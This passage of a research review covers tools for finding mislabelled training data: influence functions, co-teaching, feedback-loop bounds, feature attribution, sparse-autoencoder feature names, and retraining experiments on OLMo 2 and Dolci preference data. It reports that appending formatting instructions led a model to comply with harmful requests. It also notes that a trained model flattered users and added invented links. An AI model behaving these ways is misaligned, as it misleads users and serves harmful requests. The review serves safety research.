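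If the new label is wrong, the old image will often be a genuine 7, which helps the reviewer see the mistake. Teso and colleagues also illustrate the opposite case, in which the new label is correct and the model predicts 7 because the old image is mislabelled. A screen with only a flag and a suggested label would show the reviewer a confident suggestion without revealing that it depended on an earlier error. CINCER shows the reviewer the faulty example so that they can fix it.

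That only works if the reviewer questions both images. Someone who takes the old image as proof will change the correct label to 7, and the dataset will then contain two errors that support each other. The case is an illustration, so it doesn't show how often this happens.

The researchers tested CINCER on five datasets in which they had randomly changed 20% of the labels. CINCER found about 75% of the wrong labels, compared with about 50% for other methods, and about 5% of the pairs it showed contained no error. Roughly a third of its corrections were to older examples, which a system that checks only new examples would not have corrected.

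Random errors are an easy test because a mislabelled 7 usually has many correctly labelled neighbours. Teso and colleagues expect systematic errors to affect whole groups of counter-examples. Correcting one would leave the others supporting the same wrong prediction, so they suggest extending the method to correct groups.

### The limits of simulated reviewers

These studies simulate a very capable reviewer. Teso and Kersting assume that the reviewer's corrections are right and that it never misses an irrelevant highlighted feature. (They also surveyed 17 students, who rated a model after watching prepared sessions but didn't correct anything.) Popordanoska and colleagues describe their simulated teacher as "helpful and cooperative".

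The experiments varied how attentive the simulated reviewer was. At the highest setting in the later experiments, it picked the worst rule about 90% of the time, and at a lower setting only 50–80% of the time, with similar results. But an inattentive simulated reviewer only picks a less useful rule. It still finds a real mistake under that rule and labels it correctly, and its lapses are unrelated to the model's answer.

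People's mistakes are likely to lean toward the model's answer because of anchoring and automation bias. People also get tired, while a simulated reviewer works as well in round 100 as in round 1. The simulations measure effort by the number of queries rather than the time they take, so a page of rules counts as much effort as a single photograph.

The simulated reviewer is perfect, so the successes are best cases. The failures are more informative, because a real reviewer would not have been shown the missing red clusters either.

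### Loops with no reviewer

At the other extreme, a model can label its own training data without a person checking the labels. In pseudo-labelling, a model trains on a few human labels, predicts labels for the unlabelled examples, and then trains on both sets. If a prediction is wrong, training on it makes the model more confident in the mistake. Arazo, Ortego and colleagues (2019) call this overfitting to wrong pseudo-labels "confirmation bias" in *Pseudo-Labeling and Confirmation Bias in Deep Semi-Supervised Learning*.

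They measured it on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, using either 500 or 4,000 human labels. With 500, a training batch of 100 images contained on average only about one with a human label. As one safeguard, they repeated the human-labelled images so that every batch contained at least 16 of them. They also tried mixup, which discourages overconfidence by training the network on blends of two images, with the labels blended to match.

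| Training method | Error with 500 human labels | Error with 4,000 human labels |
|---|---|---|
| Pseudo-labels without safeguards | 52.4% | 11.4% |
| At least 16 human-labelled images per batch | 35.1% | 10.9% |
| Mixup | 32.1% | 7.2% |
| Both | 13.7% | 6.9% |

A network trained on the 500 human labels alone had an error of about 44%, although under somewhat different settings, so the pseudo-labels probably did more harm than good without safeguards. The first safeguard greatly reduced the error without new human labels, by using the existing 500 more often. In a different network, however, even the two safeguards together left an error of 29.5% until the researchers added further measures.

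Arazo and colleagues also found that the network's certainty in its wrong predictions rose sharply during training. A few rounds of self-training can therefore hide errors from any tool that flags uncertain examples. *Active Self-Semi-Supervised Learning for Few Labeled Samples (2022)* reports that much of the damage may occur early in training, and that better pseudo-labels at that stage improve the final result.

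### Two networks that check each other

If a model tends to confirm its own mistakes, a second model might catch them. In *Co-teaching*, Han, Yao and colleagues (2018) trained two networks at once on data with many wrong labels. Neural networks tend to learn common patterns before they memorize exceptions, so early in training a low loss suggests that a label is correct. In each batch, each network selected the examples on which its own loss was lowest, and the other network trained on them. Han and colleagues compare this to students who struggle to find mistakes in their own exam papers but can find them in a classmate's.

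The researchers tested co-teaching on handwritten digits after changing 45% of the labels, always replacing a given digit with the same wrong one. Ordinary training reached 56.5% accuracy, a method in which a single network selects its own examples reached 80.9%, and co-teaching reached 87.6%. When only 20% of the labels were changed, at random, co-teaching's advantage over the single network shrank to about half a percentage point. The researchers also gave the algorithm the proportion of wrong labels, which a developer would have to estimate.

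The two networks had the same design and learned from the same labels, and differed mainly in their random starting values. That difference is enough to make them disagree about isolated mistakes, but it doesn't help with an error that most annotators make. Han and colleagues note that once more than half the labels in a category have changed to the same wrong answer, no method can recover the right one from the labels without further assumptions. A second model trained on the same preference data is therefore a weak check on that data.

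Patterned errors cause trouble even below that level. In *DivideMix*, Li, Socher and Hoi (2020) also let each of two networks sort the training data for the other. When 40% of the labels in CIFAR-10 were wrong in a consistent way, ordinary training quickly drove the loss on most examples close to zero, so the loss no longer separated right labels from wrong ones. Penalizing confident predictions early in training restored some of the difference. *SemiNLL (2020)* points out that DivideMix sorts the data only once per pass, so the effects of wrongly sorted examples build up until the next pass. Its variant sorts every batch instead.

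### When feedback stays bounded

Fresh human labels can stop a loop from drifting indefinitely. Taori and Hashimoto (2022), in *Data Feedback Loops*, worked out how far a bias can grow when people and a model both add to the training data. Each round adds m examples with human labels and k examples with labels from the latest model, and then a new model trains on everything collected so far. The bias could be any average property of the labels, such as the proportion of medical workers labelled as nurses. If training never adds more than δ to the bias already in the data, the model's bias stays within

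((m + k) / m) × δ

of the bias in the original human labels, however many rounds there are.

The limit on excess bias depends on the share of new labels that come from people. Suppose the training data has settled at an excess bias of b. The model's new labels then have an excess of b + δ, and the new human labels have none. For the mixture to stay at b, the model's share of the new labels, k/(m + k), times b + δ must equal b, which gives b = kδ/m. The excess in the model's labels is therefore b + δ = (m + k)δ/m. This limit is 2δ if half of the new labels come from people and 5δ if a fifth do. If none do, there is no limit.

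Taori and Hashimoto call a training procedure consistently calibrated if its models reproduce the bias of their training data to within δ. The size of δ depends on how the model chooses its answers. If nobody can tell nurses from doctors in a set of photographs, and two thirds of the labels are "nurse", a model that always gives the most likely answer will label everyone a nurse, while one that answers "nurse" two thirds of the time will keep the original proportion. Besides consistent calibration, the theorem assumes that δ doesn't grow with the dataset, that the kinds of input stay the same, and that the new human labels resemble the original ones.

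The experiments fit this account fairly well. In an image dataset that was half dogs, the proportion of "dog" predictions rose by only 0.8 percentage points over 90 rounds, even though 80% of the new labels came from the model. Accuracy improved meanwhile, so a developer who tracked only accuracy would have missed the growing bias. In a dataset of everyday activities, a group of images had 70% female labels, but the first model predicted "female" for 90% of them. That gap gives a δ of about 20 points, which puts the limit above 100%, so it guarantees nothing. After 16 rounds, the models predicted "female" at least 95% of the time, even when half of the new labels came from people.

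Taori and Hashimoto also repeatedly trained GPT-2, a 2019 language model, on data that included its own continuations of sentences. When GPT-2 searched for the most probable text, the average number of quotation marks in its continuations grew from 2.5 to 5.7 in 13 rounds, which exceeded the estimated limit. When it drew at random from the more likely words, the average rose only from 0.4 to 0.6.

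A suggested label is usually the model's single most likely answer, so a loop in which reviewers approve suggestions is closer to the unstable version of this experiment. Approval also leaves fewer independent human labels in the formula. Suppose each round adds 800 labels from the model and 200 from reviewers. If the reviewers label without seeing suggestions, the limit is 5δ. If they see suggestions and approve half of their 200 without really judging them, only 100 labels are independent and the limit doubles to 10δ. If the model also selects the 200 examples, the theorem no longer applies, because Taori and Hashimoto assume that people label a random sample.

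## Tests with known errors: do the tools find wrong labels and describe them correctly?

If a reviewer approves suggestions without judging them, the tool's mistakes enter the training data, so the quality of the labels depends on how often the tool is right. Researchers can measure this only if they know which labels are wrong, so they usually create the errors themselves.

In the standard test, researchers take a dataset with trustworthy labels, change some of the labels at random, and train a model on it. The tool then ranks the examples from most to least suspect, and the researchers count how many changed labels a reviewer would find by checking, say, the top 10% of the ranking. *Learning to Weight Parameters for Training Data Attribution* (2025) follows this design, changing 10% of the labels and ranking 5,000 examples. It scores the ranking by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen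 wrong label ranks above a randomly chosen right one. A random ranking scores 0.5 and a perfect one scores 1.

The AUC measures only how well the tool chooses which examples to flag. With two possible labels, flagging an example also determines its replacement label, but with ten, the tool would have to propose one, and the AUC doesn't test whether it proposes the right one.

Retraining the model without an example would check the tool's score more directly. But retraining takes more computing power than planting errors, and its results can be less clear. Random variation between training runs can hide the effect of removing the example, as Bareeva, Yolcu and colleagues (2024) point out in their paper on *quanda*, a software toolkit for testing training-data attribution. They also warn that research groups have built their tests on different assumptions, so results from separate papers are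 often not directly comparable.

### Influence functions and self-influence

*Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions* (2020) sets out the calculation behind influence functions. In slightly simplified notation, extra weight on one training example changes the model's parameters by

dθ/dεᵢ = −H⁻¹ ∇L(zᵢ), where H = (1/n) Σⱼ ∇²L(zⱼ)

Here θ is the model's parameters, zᵢ is the training example, εᵢ is the extra weight on it, and L is the loss. The gradient, ∇L(zᵢ), is the direction in which the loss on zᵢ rises fastest, so the minus sign moves the parameters towards a better fit to that example. The Hessian, H, measures how sharply the average loss over all n examples curves. Where the rest of the data tightly constrains the parameters, the curvature is high, and multiplying by H⁻¹ shrinks the movement.

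The influence of zᵢ on the model's loss for another example, z, is then

influence(zᵢ, z) = ∇L(z)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(zᵢ)

A positive score means that training on zᵢ helps the model give z its label. Self-influence is the score of an example on itself, with z = zᵢ. It is high when the label contradicts the rest of the data, because the model can learn the label only from that example, and low when many other examples support the label, because the model would have predicted it anyway. The calculation needs no list of known errors, so it is convenient for a first search of a dataset.

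Koh and Liang (2017) introduced influence functions to modern machine learning in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*. In one test, they flipped 10% of the labels in a set of emails, trained a simple spam filter, and simulated a reviewer who checked the emails in order of self-influence. The reviewer found the wrong labels in fewer checks than when checking the emails at random or in order of training loss.

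A simple spam filter suits the method because H is small enough to calculate. For a network with a million parameters, H has a trillion entries, so researchers have to approximate it. In *Detecting labeling bias using influence functions* (2026), the method found over 90% of the mislabelled images of handwritten digits and wrongly flagged less than 1% of the others. On chest X-rays, mislabelled images still had higher scores on average, but their scores overlapped much more with those of correctly labelled images. The paper suggests the likely causes are limited training data, a more complex model, and an approximation of H that uses only the network's last layer.

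As in the 1,000-label example, flags are less reliable in a cleaner dataset. If a tool finds 90% of wrong labels and wrongly flags 1% of right ones, about 91% of its flags are correct when 10% of the labels are wrong, but only 48% when 1% are. A test that plants errors in 10% of the data can therefore make a tool look better than it would be in practice.

Known errors also let researchers tune the tool. *Learning to Weight Parameters for Training Data Attribution* divides each self-influence score by the sum of the highest scores, using the top 10 for one network and the top 100 for another because those settings worked best. A developer with real data can't tell which setting works best without first finding some of the errors.

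### Rare examples and systematic errors

A simple case shows why random errors are easy to find. Suppose a model can't tell a group of examples apart, so all it can learn about them is how common each of two labels is. If s is the share of the group that has the same label as a given example, the gradient has size 1 − s, H is s(1 − s), and the formula reduces to

self-influence = (1 − s) / s

The score depends only on how unusual the label is within the group.

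| 100 examples that look alike to the model | Score of the less common label | Score of the more common label |
|---|---|---|
| 10 random errors, 90 right labels | 9 (wrong) | 0.11 (right) |
| 2 rare cases and 98 ordinary ones, all labelled correctly | 49 (right) | 0.02 (right) |
| 80 systematic errors, 20 right labels | 4 (right) | 0.25 (wrong) |

Random errors stand out because each is surrounded by correct labels. The two rare cases stand out even more. They could be X-rays in which a radiologist correctly diagnosed an uncommon disease that the model has not learned to recognize. *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025) describes high self-influence as typical of "outliers or mislabeled data". The score alone can't distinguish rare cases from errors. A reviewer with the right expertise could keep the rare cases, but a rule that deletes the top-ranked examples would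 remove them.

The last row covers errors that the model learns from its labels. If annotators mislabel 80 of the 100 examples in the same way, the model learns the mistake, and the tool ranks the 20 correct labels as the most suspect. A reviewer who accepted those flags would change the 20 correct labels, and all 100 would be wrong. Real networks can distinguish examples better than this and can memorize exceptions, so the exact scores won't carry over. But a test that only flips labels at random leaves out the case in which the tool ranks correct labels as more suspect than wrong ones.

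There is little direct evidence on whose data the tools wrongly flag. Based on the arithmetic, it will often be data from people who contribute few examples and whose right answers differ from the majority's. For example, a word might be affectionate in one dialect and an insult elsewhere. If speakers of that dialect wrote only a small part of the data, their correct "harmless" labels would look like errors. To test this, researchers would have to report false flags separately for each group of contributors. The chest X-ray work presents error detection as a step towards fairer systems, but a tool that mostly challenged a minority's correct labels could have the opposite effect.

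### Planted errors in data for language models

*DATE-LM*, a benchmark for training-data attribution in language models, uses errors that are harder to find than randomly flipped labels. Jiao, Pan and colleagues (2025) mixed fewer than 100 unsafe examples into 10,000 ordinary chats and trained language models on the result. They also gave each tool a separate set of unsafe examples as a reference. People had therefore already decided what counted as an error, and the tool only had to find similar examples.

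In a second version of the test, Jiao and colleagues added safe examples that resembled the unsafe ones, such as refusals of toxic requests, which developers include in real training data to make models safer. The benchmark scores each ranking by its AUPRC, which is roughly the proportion of flags that are correct, averaged as a reviewer works down the list until they have found every unsafe example. A perfect ranking scores 1, and a random one about 0.01.

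| Tool | Without similar safe examples | With similar safe examples |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity of activations, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.989 | 0.585 |
| Similarity of gradients (LESS), Llama 3.1 8B | 0.627 | 0.372 |
| Influence functions (EK-FAC), Llama 3.2 1B | 0.609 | 0.334 |
| Llama Guard 3, reading the text | 0.782 | 0.766 |
| WildGuard, reading the text | 0.827 | 0.817 |

Comparing activations worked almost perfectly in the first version, where the tool only had to distinguish toxic subjects from everyday conversation. In the second version it also had to distinguish a model that complied from one that refused, and its score fell by about 40%. Llama Guard and WildGuard, language models trained to judge whether text is safe, had no access to the activations or gradients of the model in training, and their scores barely changed.

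A large share of the false flags fell on the refusals, so a developer who deleted everything near the top of the ranking would remove some of the examples that teach the model to refuse. Deletion can still make the model safer overall, as it did when Jiao and colleagues removed the 30 examples that LESS ranked highest and retrained the model.

DATE-LM's results don't apply equally to every tool that reads activations. The benchmark doesn't include a method like Goodfire's probe, which compares two replies to the same request and so should cancel out much of what they have in common. But the results show that any tool that reads activations needs a test with lookalikes and a comparison with a model that only reads the text.

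Researchers can also plant errors that all push the model in one direction. *f-INE* (2025) describes a test that adds biased instructions about Joe Biden or abortion to a dataset for Llama 3.1 8B, then scores each training example by its influence on the trained model's sentiment about that subject. These planted errors are closer to a systematic error than randomly flipped labels are, but the researchers must still know which sentiment to measure.

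### What feature attribution shows a reviewer

A review screen may also include a feature-attribution map, which highlights the most important pixels or words. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) asked whether such maps reveal faults in a model or its training data. They tested 15 attribution methods, mostly on a network that distinguished birds from dogs.

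First, the researchers placed every bird in front of a sky and every dog in front of a bamboo forest. The network learned this shortcut and gave the matching answer 97% of the time when shown backgrounds without animals. The maps clearly showed this. They scored between 0.78 and 0.98 for similarity to a reference map based on the network's response to the background alone, where 1 means identical images.

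For the second test, Adebayo and colleagues flipped 10% of the training labels. They compared the map for each wrongly labelled image with the map from a network that had learned the correct label for the same image. The similarity was between 0.73 and 0.99 for every method, so a reviewer would have had trouble telling which map came from the wrong label. This makes sense because a dog labelled "bird" is still in the same part of the photograph, and the network has to use the same pixels to learn the wrong answer.

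Two further tests exposed other weaknesses:

- **Random parameters.** When the researchers replaced the upper layers of a trained network with random values, several methods, including guided back-propagation, still produced nearly the same maps. Those maps reveal little about what the upper layers have learned.
- **Unfamiliar images.** Some maps for pictures of clothing looked much the same whether the network had learned from clothing or from unrelated photographs, even though the two networks' rankings of the most important pixels had almost nothing in common.

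Adebayo and colleagues then asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company that sells image classifiers. Participants saw dog photographs, the breeds a model predicted, and maps from one of three methods. They rated how likely they were to recommend the model for sale, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely").

| Median rating | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
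| Normal model | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Model trained with misleading backgrounds | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Model trained with wrong labels | 1 | 2 | 1 |

The participants firmly rejected the model trained with wrong labels, but the great majority said this was because its predictions were wrong. They were less certain about the model trained with misleading backgrounds. Most noticed that the maps highlighted an unexpected part of the picture, yet some still recommended the model. A reviewer of training labels could also ignore the map and judge the answer, provided they know the subject as well as most people know dogs. Adebayo and colleagues say it is unclear whether people would rely on predictions in a field they don't know.

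Self-influence did better on the flipped labels. In a small additional test with 50 examples, a reviewer working down the ranking would have had to check an average of 11% of the training set, compared with about half in random order. Adebayo and colleagues call this promising but say it needs much more testing. Their results suggest that a map is a poor way to tell whether a label is wrong, and that comparing the example with the rest of the training data is more useful.

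### Faults that nobody suspects

The researchers knew about the sky and the bamboo before they looked at the maps, but a developer searching for unknown faults doesn't know what to look for. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) studied this situation in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, using X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs. They trained networks on images containing spurious signals, which are clues that predict the label in the training data but have no real connection to it. For example, they pasted a hospital's tag onto the hand X-rays of children who had not reached puberty, and a network learned to recognize the tag instead of the bones. Other networks learned to rely on stripes or a blurred background.

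When the researchers knew about the tag and gave the network an X-ray that contained it, the maps highlighted the tag. The blur was hard to detect even when they knew about it. The maps also partly highlighted tags for networks that ignored them, so a highlighted tag is weak evidence that the network uses it.

A developer who doesn't suspect the tag may look only at X-rays without one. For three of the four methods, the maps for these images differed between the faulty and normal networks, with a similarity of only 0.32 to 0.42. But a developer usually has just the faulty network, and nothing in its maps indicates a tag that isn't in the image. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022), however, argues that some explanations may be able to detect unknown signals.

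Adebayo and colleagues ran a study with 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before. They warned one of two groups about possible spurious signals. The participants rated dog-breed classifiers on the same five-point scale as before. Without an explanation, they gave the faulty model a median rating of 4. With any of the three types of explanation, the unwarned group gave it a 3, which is more cautious but not a rejection. In the warned group, only TCAV users rejected the model, with a median of 2. TCAV measures how strongly a model's output depends on a concept that a person has defined, so someone had to think of the signal before the method could test for it.

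The explanations in this study helped people confirm faults they already suspected more than they helped them notice new ones. If an interpretability tool can find only faults that someone already suspects, whoever sets the criterion controls much of what the reviewer sees.

### How accurate are the names of features?

Sparse autoencoders are meant to reduce that dependence, but the reviewer then depends on the names a language model gave the features.

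In *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution*, Habibi, Lee and Seif El-Nasr (2026) had people rate a sample of these names. They trained a sparse autoencoder with 12,288 features on Llama 3.2 3B and kept 75 features whose average activity differed between harmful and harmless requests. OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini named each feature after reading requests that activated it strongly and others that didn't. Two researchers then compared 25 of the names with the 50 requests that activated each feature most strongly, using a four-point scale:

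| Score | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 0 | The name gives a minor topic and misses the most common one |
| 0.33 | The name gives one of several equally common topics and leaves out the others |
| 0.66 | The name gives what is clearly the most common topic |
| 1 | The name covers more than 90% of the topics |

The mean was 0.766. Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement between raters on which 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.648, which researchers usually describe as substantial. The typical name therefore identified the main topic but could leave out much else. Another of the study's features responded to requests for conspiracy stories, such as moon-landing hoax claims, and also to harmless requests to extract subject lines from business emails. If its name mentioned only conspiracies, a reviewer looking at a flagged email would misunderstand why the tool had flagged it.

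This result is much better than the 11.5% of accurate descriptions in the SAEVerbalizer study, but the two figures measure different things. Habibi and colleagues chose features with a visible link to harmful or harmless requests and gave partial credit, while the earlier study drew features at random. They also judged the names only against the requests with the strongest activity, although a tool could flag an example because of weaker activity. The average is also fairly imprecise because it covers only 25 names.

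Few projects check names by hand, because a sparse autoencoder can have hundreds of thousands of features. Usually another language model does the checking. It reads a name and guesses which passages activate the feature, and the name scores well if the guesses are right. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) call this a "self-referential" loop in *DECODE*, which presents a system for bringing people back into the process. They collected three descriptions, each from a different language model, for each of 16,384 features in Google's Gemma 2 9B. Three experts in interpretability then used the system to sort the features into five categories:

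- **Well explained.** The descriptions match the passages that activate the feature.
- **Missed syntax.** The descriptions leave out a pattern in the form of the words, such as a shared ending.
- **Missed context.** The descriptions leave out a shared topic or tone.
- **Noisy activation.** The passages have no coherent pattern, so no description could be right.
- **Incoherent splitting.** Two features divide a concept arbitrarily. One responded to words beginning with "sta", such as "station" and "static", but not to "state", which had its own feature.

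The last problem can go unnoticed even when a feature is named accurately. The feature for "state" had a correct description, and an expert could see the fault only by reading the two features side by side.

Each expert classified about 100 features by hand, and a classifier extended their decisions to the rest. By this estimate, 45–51% of the features were well explained and 43–46% were noisy. The figures are rough because the classifier was much less accurate than the experts.

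To compare people with automatic scores, one of the researchers labelled 233 features with help from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, without seeing the experts' answers. Against these labels, a rule based on automatic scores correctly identified only 10% of the noisy features and misclassified 58% as well explained. The experts correctly identified 67–87% of the noisy features, depending on the session. The rule did better than the experts on well-explained features, correctly identifying 84% of them, compared with 55–75% in the experts' sessions.

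Overall, each expert did only slightly better than the rule. On a scale that weights all five categories equally, where 1 is perfect, the experts scored 0.37 to 0.41 and the rule 0.36. Combining the three experts raised the score to 0.62. Much of the gain came from replacing the classifier's decisions with human ones, since at least one expert had judged every feature in the reference set by hand. The reference reflects one researcher's reading of the categories, so these scores measure agreement with that researcher more than accuracy.

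The experts' working habits also affected their judgements. Two of them read the passages and formed their own idea of a feature before looking at the descriptions, while the third read the descriptions first. For one feature, the models had agreed on the word "missing". The third expert looked for that idea, found few matches, and marked the descriptions as inadequate, but reversed the decision after looking more closely and noticing phrases such as "citation omitted". The same happened with two other features. Kim and colleagues attribute this to anchoring, which here led the expert to overcorrect and at first reject a correct description. Three people are too few to show how common the problem is, but showing the evidence before the description would be an easy precaution.

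### Tools that translate activity into text

Some newer tools describe a model's activity in whole sentences. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), at Anthropic, present one such method in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. The method uses two language models, both starting as copies of the model under study. The first turns an activation into a written description, and the second tries to reconstruct the activation from that description alone. Training rewards the pair when the reconstruction is close to the original.

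This gives the description an objective test that a feature's name lacks, but the test is indirect. The training doesn't explicitly reward the first model for being truthful or easy to understand, so a description could in principle help with the reconstruction while misleading a human reader. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the descriptions became more informative as training went on, and they used other methods to confirm the findings in their case studies.

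In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026), also at Anthropic, writes that newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning. Lindsey thinks this makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitoring methods that inspect activations directly. Reviewing training labels is less urgent than monitoring a working model, so a reviewer has more time to look for other evidence. If a description concerns something in the text of an example, the reviewer can check it by reading the text. Looking inside the model should add most when the description concerns something the text doesn't show, but then the reviewer needs a second method or a retraining experiment to check it.

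## Retraining experiments on real post-training data

In a retraining experiment, researchers edit the examples a tool has flagged, train the model again from the same starting point, and compare it with a model trained on the original data. They don't need a list of known errors, so they can work with datasets that developers use in practice. The comparison can show that the flagged examples caused a behaviour, but not that the behaviour was an error.

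### How Xiao and Aranguri ranked the pairs

Xiao and Aranguri came across OLMo 2's odd weakness in LMSYS-Chat-1M, a large public collection of chatbot conversations, where some users had ended harmful requests with an instruction about length or format. After preference training, the model complied with the request for false information about a competitor in 95 of 100 replies when the request included a word limit, and in none without one. The researchers built a probe for this behaviour in five steps:

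1. Grok 4 wrote 8,000 harmful requests in 400 narrow categories. The researchers attached one to three formatting instructions to each, from a set of 12 that they had written themselves.
2. The checkpoints from before and after preference training each answered every request 100 times with the instructions and 100 times without. GPT-5-mini scored every reply for toxicity.
3. The researchers kept a request only if the later checkpoint gave toxic replies when the instructions were present, and neither checkpoint did so in any other case. Only 150 requests passed.
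4. For each of these, the earlier checkpoint processed both its own refusal and the later checkpoint's harmful reply. The researchers averaged the activations over each reply and subtracted the refusal's average from the harmful reply's.
5. They averaged the 150 differences into a single behaviour vector.

They then computed a similar vector for every training pair. If a(x, y) is the average activation in the earlier checkpoint for reply y to prompt x, the calculation is

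b = (1/150) Σₖ [a(xₖ, later reply) − a(xₖ, earlier reply)]

dᵢ = a(xᵢ, accepted reply) − a(xᵢ, rejected reply)

scoreᵢ = (b · dᵢ) / (‖b‖ ‖dᵢ‖)

The behaviour vector, b, points from refusing towards complying. The datapoint vector, dᵢ, points from the rejected reply in pair i towards the accepted one. The score is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they point in opposite directions. It is divided by the vectors' lengths so that it reflects the kind of difference between the replies, not its size.

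To check that b captured the right behaviour, Xiao and Aranguri added it to the earlier checkpoint's activations while the model was writing. The model complied more often with harmful requests, but only when the requests included formatting instructions.

### Deleting pairs, swapping labels and dropping sources

Deleting the 30,000 top-ranked pairs, about 8% of the dataset, and retraining cut harmful replies by 63%. Swapping the labels of those pairs instead cut harmful replies by 78%, but also caused a small loss on a test of school mathematics. Swapping probably does more because it reverses each pair's effect on the model, while deletion only removes it. According to the main text, deletion did not increase needless refusals, but according to the appendix, both edits increased them slightly.

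The two other rankings came from GPT-5-mini, which read the replies and compared their toxicity, and from a version of LESS, a method based on gradients. Xiao and Aranguri list edits of 3,000, 12,000 and 30,000 pairs. The probe did best at 30,000 pairs, but both other methods did better than the probe at 3,000, the size that people could most easily review.

Scoring the full dataset cost about $30 with the probe, $320 with the gradient method and $500 with GPT-5-mini. These figures exclude building the probe, which took 3.2 million scored replies (8,000 requests, each with and without instructions, answered 100 times by two checkpoints). A language model that only reads the training pairs doesn't need that preparation, so the probe's saving is clearest for a developer who reuses it.

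The largest reduction, 84%, came from dropping whole sources. The replies in the data were written by 20 models. For each model, Xiao and Aranguri calculated how often its accepted replies appeared among the 3,000 top-ranked pairs. They then removed every pair containing a reply from any of the four models whose accepted replies appeared most often. Each ranking method picked a different four, and the most effective set came from a variant of the probe that compares a pair with each of the 150 differences separately and keeps the best match.

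If all 20 models contributed equally, this rule would remove about 37% of the dataset, more than four times as many pairs as the other edits. The larger reduction therefore isn't evidence that the edit was more precise. The rule is appealing in practice because a person can make a considered decision about 20 models, but it also removes many good pairs.

### A swapped label also sets policy

All five top-ranked pairs involve comedy or mockery. In three, the user asks for a comic story with explicit content about fictional characters. In another, the user asks for a crude trading card of a real American football player, and in the last, for the poem that mocks a public figure. The accepted reply complied in every pair. Many developers would want a refusal in most of these cases, but some allow adult fiction, and ridicule of public figures has a long history as political satire. GPT-4o's preference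 for the poem is arguably a lenient judgement rather than a mistake.

In each of the five lowest-ranked pairs, the accepted reply was a refusal. One request was for a police scene with a crossdressing character, and the reply cited concerns about harmful or exploitative contexts. A developer could well consider that refusal prejudiced. In the lowest-ranked pair, the request was for exaggerated insults about an annoying person, and it used a fantasy setting to get around the model's rules.

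After the swaps, the poem pair trains OLMo 2 to refuse to mock a public figure, and the unswapped pair about a children's television show trains it to refuse sarcasm. Together, such pairs amount to a policy on satire that nobody wrote down or debated. The policy resulted from a probe built on other harmful requests, because complying with those requests produced activations similar to those produced by complying with a request for a rude poem.

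Xiao and Aranguri take the success of swapping as a sign that the dataset contains systematically mislabelled pairs. But we would expect the same result if the original labels were right under a more permissive policy. A developer who wanted fewer needless refusals could swap the lowest-ranked pairs instead, retrain, and probably report an equally successful experiment. Retraining shows how labels change the model, but the developer still has to choose between the two results.

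| Step in the OLMo 2 experiment | Who or what did it |
|---|---|
| Decided that the behaviour was an error | Xiao and Aranguri |
| Wrote the requests behind the probe | Grok 4, with formatting instructions from the researchers |
| Chose the requests that defined the behaviour | A fixed rule applied to GPT-5-mini's scores |
| Chose which pairs to flag | Similarity to the probe in OLMo 2's activations |
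| Proposed the new labels | A rule that swapped every selected pair |
| Accepted or rejected each swap | Nobody |
| Screened the test requests and graded the replies | GPT-5-mini |

The researchers describe ten pairs but report no human review of the 30,000 flags. The experiment therefore doesn't show how many swaps a careful reviewer would have rejected, or whether rejecting them would have made the retrained model better or worse.

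### Showing people the concepts in a dataset

Bhalla and colleagues ask people to judge concepts instead of pairs. Each concept is a group of sparse-autoencoder features that tend to occur together. For each type of prompt and each concept, the researchers calculate

Δ = (average of u inside the group) − (average of u outside it)

where u measures how much more strongly the concept appears in a pair's accepted reply than in its rejected one. Suppose that u for refusal averages −0.3 on prompts about illicit fiction and +0.1 on everything else. Then Δ is −0.4, which means that the labels favour compliance for that kind of fiction even though they favour refusal overall. An average over the whole dataset would hide this.

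In the ranked display, the user can pick a type of prompt and see which concepts the labels reward there, or pick a concept and see where the labels reward it. If the user rejects a concept, software applies the chosen remedy throughout the training data or the training process. Bhalla and colleagues report no study of how well users make these choices.

Retraining experiments tested whether the rankings predict what a model learns. Predictions that started from concepts matched the actual changes after training with an R² of 0.9, where 1 is a perfect match, compared with 0.58 for predictions that started from types of prompt. Many of the prompt groups contained about 0.1% of the data, or about 260 pairs in Dolci. A person could read that many in an afternoon, so the less reliable predictions are also easier to check by hand.

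The researchers also planted five traits in the training data for Llama 3.1 8B: cheerfulness, formality, overconfidence, avoidance of conflict, and a habit of mentioning goblins. They altered the replies for 5% of the prompts in each of two training stages, and about half of the resulting model's replies mentioned goblins. All the remedies could reduce the planted traits, but removing individual words and word fragments worked less well for broad traits such as cheerfulness. GPT-4.1-mini wrote the examples from which the researchers derived a direction for each trait, and GPT-4.1 graded the outcome. The researchers supplied each trait in advance, so the experiment tests the remedies more than the search for unknown problems.

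### What the search found in Dolci

Dolci's labels, like those of OLMo 2's dataset, came largely from automatic rules. The RLHF Book's *from research to practice*, a set of teaching slides, outlines a recipe that takes the accepted reply from a small model and the rejected reply from an even smaller one, using size as a proxy for quality. For Olmo 3, the developers added weak models to the pool and selected the worst reply. Such a rule can easily reward a capable model's compliance over a weaker model's refusal, even if no one considered whether the request was harmful.

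Bhalla and colleagues found that training on Dolci made models more likely to comply with harmful requests. They also found narrower effects. The trained model flattered users who asked pseudo-profound questions about physics, recognized which benchmark a question came from, and added links to answers on sensitive subjects. Almost all the links the researchers inspected were invented.

One group of pairs concerned fan fiction in which characters relax in a pond and pass gas, killing the fish. The accepted replies contained the scene, and the rejected ones were polite refusals. Goodfire calls the group "very unwelcome" and doubts that Ai2 wanted to teach this behavior. But the scene is hardly dangerous, and a developer who dislikes needless refusals might keep the labels. The tool found a pattern that nobody would have tested for, but people can reasonably disagree about whether it is an error.

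The remedies worked best on refusals. The most consistent one changes the reward for a reply from r to

r′ = r − λs

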